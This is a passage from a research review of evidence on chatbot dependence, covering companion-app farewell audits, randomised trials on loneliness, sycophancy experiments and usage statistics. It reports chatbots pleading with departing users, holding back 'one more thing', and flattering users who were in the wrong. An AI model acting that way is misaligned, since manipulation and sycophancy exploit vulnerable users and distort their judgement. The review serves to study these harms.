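All three benchmarks treat some version of this phrase as a warning sign. EUDAIMONIA lists it as a hook, and Kaffee and colleagues say it presents the chatbot as a constant companion.

There is a good case for calling a chatbot's invitation to talk any time courtesy. People say "call me any time" to a grieving friend, and nobody suspects them of just wanting more calls. A chatbot's offer is also close to true, since it can answer at any hour. Someone who has just described a terrible day might find a reply without that warmth cold, and might be worse off for it.

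But when a friend makes this offer, both people know it has limits. The friend has to sleep, and will eventually suggest seeing a doctor or getting out of the house. A chatbot's offer has no such limits, and the company may profit when a lonely person accepts it. The phrase could also make it easier for that person to put off calling anyone else.

The context of the phrase matters more than its wording. The o3-mini reply in INTIMA also told the user that they deserved care from the people around them, which makes it different from a reply that offers only the chatbot's support. The user's request matters too. "I'm always here" responds to something the user has raised if it follows a message about a bereavement, but not if it follows a question about a spreadsheet formula. EUDAIMONIA's definition accounts for this by focusing on what goes beyond the user's request, but its scoring rules require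 the judge to flag a reply if any listed pattern appears.

None of the benchmarks measured whether the phrase makes people use a chatbot more, or whether they would object if it did. Using the method of the farewell experiments, a developer could randomly add or remove the phrase, count return visits over the next month, and then ask users how they felt about that use. Until someone does this, the phrase is weak evidence of exploitation. A reply that holds back "one more thing" after the user has said goodbye is stronger evidence, because the user has already said they want to leave.

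### Why the chatbot says it

An audit records what a chatbot says, but the same words could have several causes. Language models learn from human writing, in which hosts protest that guests are leaving early and lovers in novels beg each other to stay. A model could copy these habits even if nobody had trained it to keep users talking. Training on engagement or approval can also produce replies that urge users to stay, as can a company's hidden instructions.

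On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas and colleagues chose popular characters at random for each conversation. If some of those characters were designed to be possessive, a reply in which one grabs the user's arm may be the dramatic role-play their fans wanted. Such a reply could still keep people from leaving, but it would be weaker evidence of the company's aims.

Benchmark researchers draw conflicting conclusions about causes from the same type of evidence. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, while Kaffee and colleagues write that companionship behaviours "emerge naturally" from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Neither group tested its explanation. Testing the second, for example, would require comparing the same model before and after that training. A trend across many models, such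 as the rise in relationship-seeking that other researchers measured in 100 models, is compatible with both explanations.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that some companion platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but they leave open where these replies come from and whether designers know about them. One of their results shows that an app's rate of manipulative replies to farewells is a poor guide to how hard the company optimises for engagement. Chai had publicly described selecting replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate among the five apps that used manipulative replies. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, and the researchers reached it through a developer interface, so its low rate doesn't exonerate the company.

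Better comparisons could narrow down the cause. Researchers could count how often people respond to a goodbye in these ways, to get a baseline for imitation. They could also run the model behind an app with and without the app's instructions. If the bare model gave such replies to 5 per cent of farewells and the finished app to 59 per cent, imitation alone could not explain the difference. Internal A/B tests would show whether the company had noticed that these replies prolonged conversations and had kept them for that reason.

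The apps' owners may not have known about these replies in 2025, but the study named their products, and Flourish had shown that a chatbot could simply say goodbye. If a repeat audit shows an app still pleading with departing users after its owner has read the study, the owner has chosen to keep those replies, wherever they first came from.

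## Randomised trials of chatbot use and dependence

An audit can show that a companion app sends pleading messages to users who try to leave, but not whether those messages make users lonelier or more attached a month later. To find out, researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to periods with and without one, mostly for two to four weeks. Most of the effects they found are small. Heavy users fared worse, but researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbots.

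### Heavy use in the OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person to have personal conversations (such as what they were grateful for), non-personal conversations (such as how historical events shaped technology) or conversations about anything they liked, which made nine groups in all. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

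In the revised version of the paper, neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all of them, whichever group they were in.

Participants decided for themselves how long to talk to ChatGPT, and their averages ranged from 1 minute a day to nearly 28, so the correlation between longer use and greater loneliness doesn't show that longer use makes people lonelier. Suppose two people start the month equally lonely, and in the second week one of them goes through a break-up, starts talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night and ends the month lonelier than the other. The chatbot may have deepened that person's loneliness, eased it a little or made no difference, and longer use would correlate with greater loneliness in every case. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at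 the start, but that can't correct for what happened to them afterwards.

The paper's first version, from March 2025, had a different summary, which reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, that these advantages shrank at high levels of use, and that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. All three claims were about people who used the chatbot for similar lengths of time. Comparing people in this way can undo the benefit of randomising, because the mode affected how long they talked. People using the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text. If only lonely people talked to the text version for ten minutes a day, while the livelier voice kept some contented people talking that long too, the voice group would look less lonely among ten-minute users even if the voice changed nobody's loneliness.

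The revised result is more reliable but narrow, because every group used the same chatbot for about five minutes a day. The trial suggests that switching a light user from text to voice makes little difference, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of an hour's use a day. The first version also reported that participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable over the month. That result is hard to interpret because no group went without the chatbot, and the season could have caused both changes.

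A later analysis of the same trial, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), did find that the assigned topic affected whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. After a month of personal conversations, preference for humans had fallen by 10.3 per cent and preference for AI had risen by 11.6 per cent. After open-ended conversations, the fall was 5.4 per cent and the rise was 9.5 per cent, and after non-personal ones there was almost no change.

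Because the study assigned topics at random, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation with heavy use. Shi and colleagues argue that people discover the chatbot is better at emotional support than they expected, and so turn to it again. However, they measured what people said they would prefer, not whom they confided in afterwards, and the revised paper found no significant effect of topic on how much people socialised. Coming to see ChatGPT as a decent listener is also far from depending on it.

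### Setting the dose of warmth

The trial with OpenAI varied what people talked about and whether they typed or spoke. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's personality and kept the rest of the chatbot as similar as they could.

They did this from inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that determines what the model writes. The researchers trained another list of the same length, called a steering vector, which makes friendly, relationship-seeking replies more likely when added to the activations of one layer and less likely when subtracted:

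new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets the direction and strength of the steering. At λ = 1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was Meta's unmodified Llama-3.1-70B. Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of style midway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

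In the main trial, 2,028 British adults had a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks with a chatbot set to one of five values of λ. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

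The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above 0) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). All measures are ratings from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
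| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |

Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate levels of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and fell at λ = 1, perhaps because users found the display of feeling excessive or false. A company seeking to maximise engagement would therefore choose a moderately warm personality over the most affectionate one.

The warm chatbots' lead over the cold ones in engagement ratings also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points a session. This rise accounted for more than half of the narrowing. Companies that train on people's first impressions will therefore overestimate how much users value warmth in the long run.

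### Do wanting and liking come apart?

Separation distress, or how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions of the chatbot. It rose somewhat faster with the warmer versions, even as people found those less engaging. Kirk and colleagues see this as a sign that wanting had begun to separate from liking, the pattern that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction.

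To look for this pattern in individuals, they worked out whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23 per cent of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of "dependency formation". The table gives reason for caution. Wanting rose for 68 per cent of participants, and liking fell for 41 per cent. If the two changes were independent, 28 per cent would have shown both (0.68 × 0.41). The lower actual figure means that people who came to like the chatbot less were, as one would expect, less likely than others to want it more. The 23 per cent also includes anyone whose ratings moved in these directions, however slightly.

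The comparison between randomised groups is more convincing. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fell into this category. When people also discussed their emotional lives, as they might on a companion app, it was one more for every 11. Warmth therefore seems to produce the pattern in some people, although the pattern is much milder than dependence or addiction.

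The measure of wanting also has a problem. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and most of the increase came in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good. People can feel sad at the end of a pleasant month without any urge to go back. The rise in people's intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting in the usual sense, but the second trial found no such effect a month after a single session.

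At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Participants earned a fixed wage, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44 per cent did it. The odds were twice as high as in a single-session trial, which implies that about 28 per cent did so there. So more than half of the goodbyes may have been ordinary politeness. People with relationship-seeking chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye overall, partly because many people also said it to the coldest version. Of those who did, 16 per cent felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

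### No gain in wellbeing

People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, relationship-seeking had made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimate was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. With that margin, the trial could probably have detected an effect not much larger than the 0.06 improvement in emotional state from leaving Facebook. There was no significant difference in loneliness and social connection either.

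People who discussed their emotional lives finished in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations did not necessarily do harm. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotions were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were slightly better off. But people were not randomly assigned between trials, so Kirk and colleagues suggest only that a month of emotional conversations may have taken time that people could have spent on something better.

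Memory had almost no effect on attachment or wellbeing, although participants clearly noticed it. Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap how much a chatbot can remember from earlier emotional conversations, because they expect memory to speed up attachment. This result is evidence against that popular remedy, though four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter. For now, the chatbot's manner looks like the more important target.

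### The trend across 100 models

To see where ordinary chatbots fall on their scale, Kirk and colleagues sent 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 scored each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, more than halfway from the unmodified Llama to the level at which appeal and attachment peaked.

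This would be expected if developers train on people's reactions to short conversations, in which warm chatbots do best. It doesn't show that any developer set out to encourage attachment. One model did all the scoring, and scores for this kind of behaviour can vary a lot between judge models. Even so, a rise over three years is harder to dismiss than any single chatbot's score. The trend may not have continued, since xAI's models had improved greatly on the EUDAIMONIA benchmark by September 2026.

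### After the payments stop

People could form a habit of using a chatbot even if it leaves their wellbeing unchanged. During a trial, participants talk to the chatbot because researchers pay them to, so the best time to look for a habit is after the trial ends.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 Americans to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games from The New York Times, such as Wordle. They paid $110 for the full study, plus weekly bonuses for taking part on most days. Four weeks after it ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey:

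| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on after the study | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still going four weeks later | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

Even allowing for chance, retention was probably at least 25 percentage points higher for the word games than for Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, notes that this result complicates the view that companion apps are inherently addictive.

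Wordle, however, is a hard product to match, because it offers one new puzzle a day, takes a few minutes, and gives people something to compare with their friends. That fewer people kept using Replika doesn't show that it forms no habits, and 6 of the 65 people were still talking to a companion they had not chosen. The result does show that most people assigned a companion can drop it easily. It also shows that a habit is weak evidence of harm, since few people worry about the 40 per cent who were still doing word puzzles.

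A Canadian trial had a similar result. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-year university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. According to UBC's summary, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students with a human partner were the most likely to keep going afterwards, followed by those with the chatbot and then the journal writers.

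### Two weeks without AI

Both of those trials gave people a chatbot they had not asked for. To study people who already rely on one, researchers have to take it away, as economists did with Facebook. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid half of them, chosen at random, to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant sites and could detect messages sent to ChatGPT from any device.

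This also tests habit. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who had been paid to use their phones less were still using them less weeks later. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had gone without AI for longer reported spending less time on it two weeks after the break, by 0.43 standard deviations. But the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. People may have overestimated how much they had cut down, or the effect may have been too small to detect in the smaller sample.

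Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks. They also reported seeing more people in person and having more support, and they worked about as many hours as before. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the loss of a companion was an unlikely explanation, and the researchers looked for others in participants' own accounts. Of those who described their social lives during the break, about 8 per cent said they had turned to other people for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as recipes from relatives. Someone who asks ChatGPT, rather than a colleague, about a spreadsheet misses the conversation about the weekend that might have followed. Another 9 per cent mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. But 42 per cent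 noticed little or no change in their social lives, which fits a small average effect.

If this explanation is right, an assistant could make people slightly lonelier simply by being useful, even if it didn't flatter them, plead with them or keep them talking. The harm would then have nothing to do with engagement optimisation, and a design that answered questions faster might even increase it.

This trial has several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. More of the one-day group dropped out (26 per cent, against 14 per cent), although adjusting for this gave similar results. The trial was also designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the effect found, and a small effect that only just reaches statistical significance often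 shrinks in repeat studies.

Two weeks later, the gap in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations, among the 442 people who replied to the follow-up. This supports the case, but if their use of ChatGPT had largely returned to normal, as the records suggest, their current use can't explain why they were still less lonely. Perhaps some of them had kept up the new contacts.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not. If each extra minute made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. This is another reason to doubt that heavy use caused the worse outcomes in the trial by Fang and colleagues.

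### Why the results on loneliness differ

Some of these trials found no effect on loneliness and others did, but they made different comparisons.

| Trial | What people did | Compared with | Difference in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT by voice or on set topics, four weeks | ChatGPT by text or on any topic | None detected |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm chatbot, four weeks | Cold chatbot | None detected |
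| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, three weeks | Word games | None detected |
| Li and colleagues | Supportive chatbot, two weeks | One-sentence journal | None detected |
| Zhao and colleagues | No AI assistants, two weeks | One day without them | Lower by 0.10 standard deviations |

These results can all be true. In the first four trials, people talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day on top of their normal lives, and ten minutes with Replika leaves nearly all of the day unchanged. Zhao and colleagues removed access to chatbots that people already used in their work and evenings, so there was more to change.

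The other comparison in the Canadian trial did produce a difference. Students who texted a stranger became less lonely, by around 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. The researchers suggest that people may need to give support as well as receive it. They also warn that their students had plenty of chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an older person living alone.

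The results also depend on when people are asked how they feel. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt happier immediately after short conversations with a chatbot than after writing about the same topics alone. Sam also improved students' mood compared with the journal, and warm chatbots improved participants' mood in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. None of these improvements carried over into lasting wellbeing. If a company asks people how they feel as they close the app, the answers will be positive and may be accurate, but they are a poor guide to how those people will feel in a month.

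### What flattery does to people

Warmth and flattery often come together. In tests before their trials, Kirk and colleagues raised λ from its lowest to its highest setting, and the model's sycophancy score rose from 37 to 89 per cent. The effects they measured in the trials may therefore have been partly due to the model agreeing with participants every day. Other researchers have tested agreement separately.

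In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, approved of what users had done. The models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster about half the time.

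The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, on seven-point scales, those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves about 13 per cent more likely to return to it with similar questions.

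The other two experiments used invented quarrels and found larger effects. They also tested two possible remedies, giving the reply a machine-like tone and telling people that it came from an AI, but neither reduced the reply's effect on people's judgement. An AI label may be useful for other reasons, but it probably won't protect people from flattery.

The experiments have two main weaknesses. They didn't include a neutral chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism. If a disapproving chatbot leaves people chastened, the group whose chatbot agreed with them will look self-righteous by comparison. And although the title mentions dependence, the researchers measured trust and a stated willingness to return after one conversation, which most people would also report for any service they found useful.

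*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed both weaknesses by including a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and by following people for three weeks. In the main trial, 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot.

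Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between how people rated AI and how they rated friends and family as sources of advice by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People also became less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, though they spent as much time with others as before. The researchers think that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends seem like harder work. An earlier experiment of theirs supports this. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to have to try harder to make a friend or partner understand the same problem.

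These effects are small, and the satisfaction result was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues measured something slightly different, but this result suggests that some of the gap they found came from the chatbot that disapproved.

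The trial's findings also differ from those of Kirk and colleagues on whether people feel more understood by a chatbot over time. In Kirk's trial, people felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warm versions. In Ibrahim's, they felt more understood, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic chatbot. The two teams used different chatbots and different topics, and Kirk's participants talked to theirs somewhat more often. The appeal of friendliness may also fade while the appeal of agreement doesn't. Nobody has tested that directly, so it would be rash to assume that the appeal of an engaging chatbot always fades.

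In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, without labels, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these participants, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who wanted objective advice more often picked the challenging one. Nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other two, so a company that offered several styles would lose fewer of them than one that gave everybody the sycophantic chatbot.

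### The people trials miss

All of these participants were volunteers, and researchers paid most of them for their time. Payment keeps people in a trial, but it hides how strongly a chatbot draws people back when they aren't paid, which is what critics most want to know. It can also exclude the people most attached to chatbots, since the trial by Zhao and colleagues was closed to anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week. In the trial with OpenAI, 72 per cent of participants had never used a companion app.

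None of these trials had people use a chatbot for longer than four weeks. That is long enough for the novelty to wear off, but perhaps too short for people to stop calling their friends. Some effects may build up over many months, since Zhao and colleagues found a link with the age of people's accounts, although people who signed up early may differ in other ways.

Rare harm is the hardest to detect. If a warm chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, Kirk's main trial would probably have included one such case or none, because about 800 people in it had a relationship-seeking version. The averages would barely have moved. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean a million people. Guingrich and Graziano used loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures to identify the more vulnerable people in their chatbot group. These people and the rest of the group reported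 similar effects on their relationships. But the vulnerable group had only 31 people, and a person in the middle of a breakdown is unlikely to sign up for three weeks of daily tasks and screenshots.

Researchers also can't ethically assign someone in crisis to a chatbot they expect to do harm. But they could assign people in crisis to a safer version of the chatbot those people already use, and see whether they do better. A companion app company is well placed to run that trial. With users' consent, it could add a short loneliness questionnaire to an A/B test as large as Chai's, follow people for a year, and compare its usual chatbot with one that lets users leave when they say goodbye.

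## Surveys, usage records and scales of dependence

Usage records and surveys are the obvious sources for estimating how common dependence and overuse are. Companies' records cover millions of people who never volunteered for a trial, and one survey has followed companion app users for a year. Because nobody assigned these people to use a chatbot more or less, it is harder to tell what caused what than in a trial. The published rates also depend heavily on what each researcher decided to count.

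### How much chatbot use is emotional

By July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a representative sample of its conversations by topic. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent. More than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work, but few of them were emotional. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages, and games or role-play for 0.4 per cent.

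At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9 per cent is nearly 50 million. The percentage does not show how many people send these messages. The same figure could result if every user wrote one message in fifty about a relationship, or if one user in fifty wrote about nothing else. The second case would be much more worrying.

Anthropic published similar figures for Claude in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). It found that 2.9 per cent of about 4.5 million conversations had an emotional or psychological motive, such as coaching, counselling or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of the conversations. The study did not analyse individual users, so it could not examine dependence.

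More recent figures are higher, but they count different things:

| Product and year | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Claude, 2025 | Conversations with an emotional motive | 2.9% |
| Claude, 2026 | Conversations asking what to do in one's personal life | 6% |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | Conversations seeking life advice | 15% |

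The last figure comes from the internal OpenAI document that reporters described in November 2026. The table does not show that emotional use grew nearly eightfold. More than half of the 6 per cent in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) concerned health or careers, and someone asking whether to accept a job offer wants advice rather than company. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the category, or about 0.7 per cent of all the conversations studied. Emotional use may well have grown, but to show this a company would have to run the same software on conversations from both years.

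Anthropic's software found sycophancy in 25 per cent of guidance conversations about relationships, compared with 9 per cent of all guidance conversations. Claude was also more likely to give way when people argued with it, and people argued most about relationships.

A small share of use can matter a great deal to the people involved. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 on the Reddit forum in the first week after OpenAI released the model in August 2025. At least 406 of them, or 30.5 per cent, involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. People who post on a forum are not typical users, and someone who has lost a confidant has more reason to complain than someone who uses the chatbot to check spelling. Still, distress at losing a product is part of dependence, and message counts can't show it until the product changes.

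### A small group of heavy users

Researchers have to follow individual accounts to find out whether emotional use is spread across many users or concentrated among a few. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, did this in late 2024 with people who spoke to ChatGPT through its Advanced Voice Mode. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, and kept following anyone who had made the list. Software checked the transcripts for 25 signs of emotional use, such as loneliness, expressions of affection or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. The researchers analysed more than 3 million conversations in all.

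About 6,000 of the heavy users spoke mainly English. For most signs, the majority of these people showed the sign in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations, or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

An average hides this pattern. If a tenth of users had emotional content in 29 per cent of their conversations and nobody else had any, the overall share would be 2.9 per cent, the same as Anthropic's figure for Claude. The concentration on ChatGPT is probably real, but the researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the people at the top for loneliness may not be those at the top for affection.

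Phang and colleagues also tracked changes over three months among heavy users with at least 14 days of use. Signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or became less common, but they increased in a small group. This is some evidence that heavy use doesn't normally lead to attachment. The records can't show whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives caused the increase.

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. People who called it a friend also showed more affection in their conversations, which suggests that the software measuring affection was detecting something real. The pop-up appeared only on the website, but OpenAI had first offered the voice mode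 on phones, so the survey would have missed many of its intended respondents. The study also excluded anyone who had reported being under 18.

### Counting something rare

OpenAI has since estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that around 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week and 0.03 per cent of messages show signs of a worrying attachment to ChatGPT. Such signs include an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Among a billion weekly users, 0.15 per cent is 1.5 million people.

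The company warned that these estimates could change materially, because software that looks for something rare makes many false alarms. For example, 1,000 of a million users might really have this kind of attachment. If the software detects 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.08 per cent of everyone else, it flags 700 real cases and about 800 false ones, or 0.15 per cent of users when the true rate is 0.1 per cent. Software that made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases would also flag 0.15 per cent if the true rate were 0.3 per cent. Without knowing the error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the published figure is too high or too low.

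The figure also covers only one week at a time. A person whose attachment shows in one week out of four would be missing from most weekly counts, so the number affected over a year could be considerably larger. The figure leaves out practical dependence too. An office worker who can't write an email without ChatGPT shows no emotional attachment in the transcript, and neither does a student who chats until two in the morning and regrets it. Usage records show researchers how long people stay, but researchers have to ask people whether they wanted to stay that long.

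### A year on Character.AI

The longest of these studies followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional friends, partners, mentors and other characters. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults, then 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, how much they confided in them, and how well their lives were going.

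People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and they went on to use them more for companionship and to confide in them more. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Among the other 331, the number whose own descriptions of the relationship suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217, so companionship can develop from use that began for other reasons.

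The link with wellbeing was small. The researchers split it into an indirect part, which runs through later use, and a direct part, which doesn't. People who used the chatbots more at the start also used them more a year later, and heavier use a year later went with lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two links gives an indirect effect of between −0.02 and −0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of early use. An effect of −0.03 would move a person from the middle of the group to just below the 49th percentile. The direct part was not statistically significant. Even together, the two parts come to only about −0.06 for intensity of use.

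The larger difficulty is that the researchers measured later use and later wellbeing in the same survey, so low wellbeing may have led to heavy use (reverse causation). As in the trial with OpenAI, adjusting for how people felt at the start can't correct for something that happened afterwards, such as losing a job shortly before the second survey.

The same problem affects the study's explanation, that chatbots displace time with other people. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others felt worse. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so all three measurements date from the same day. Moving to a new city, for example, could lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. Displacement has better support from the trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks and reported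 seeing more of others.

Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. People who had used the chatbots less at the start, and people with lower wellbeing, were more likely to come back. The researchers corrected for such differences statistically, but they could only correct for what the first survey had recorded.

### Which came first

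Repeated surveys are more informative when researchers test both directions over time. In simplified form, they fit two equations:

later wellbeing = a × earlier wellbeing + b × earlier use

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier wellbeing

If b is negative, heavy use comes before a decline in wellbeing, and if d is negative, low wellbeing comes before heavy use. Both can be negative at once, as when a lonely teenager turns to a chatbot and then sees even less of her friends.

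A study surveyed Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13 twice, a semester apart. Mental health problems in the first survey predicted AI dependence in the second, but dependence in the first did not predict mental health problems in the second. Much of the correlation between the two may therefore arise because adolescents with mental health problems turn to AI. This makes the many surveys that asked people about both only once weaker evidence that dependence harms mental health.

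This result doesn't rule out harm from chatbots. Harm that took two years to build up would not appear after one semester, and harm to a few adolescents would barely change the average. The order of events is also weaker evidence than an experiment. Bullying, for example, could make a child anxious now and lead them to confide in a chatbot three months later, even if the anxiety didn't cause them to do so.

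With three or more surveys of the same people, researchers can test whether someone feels lonelier than usual after a month of unusually heavy use. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of differences that stay the same, such as personality or a difficult family, but not the effect of events such as a break-up that change both use and loneliness. To remove that too, researchers would need to randomise something, such as access to a feature that makes people use the chatbot less.

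### How a gambling symptom becomes a chatbot symptom

Researchers who want to count dependent users need a questionnaire, and Vasiliu identified at least seven for problematic chatbot use. Many borrow from research on drugs, gambling or the internet. The usual method is to take a symptom of addiction and replace the drug or the bet with AI:

| Symptom | In gambling | Adapted to AI | An ordinary reason to agree |
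|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Feeling restless when unable to gamble | Feeling uneasy or upset when unable to use a chatbot | The chatbot is down an hour before a deadline |
| Tolerance | Betting more to get the same excitement | Using AI for more and more tasks | The user keeps finding new uses for it |
| Failed attempts to stop | Swearing off gambling, then going back | Trying to use AI less and failing | An employer now expects work at that speed |
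| Preoccupation | Planning the next bet all day | Thinking of AI first when a question comes up | It usually answers the question |

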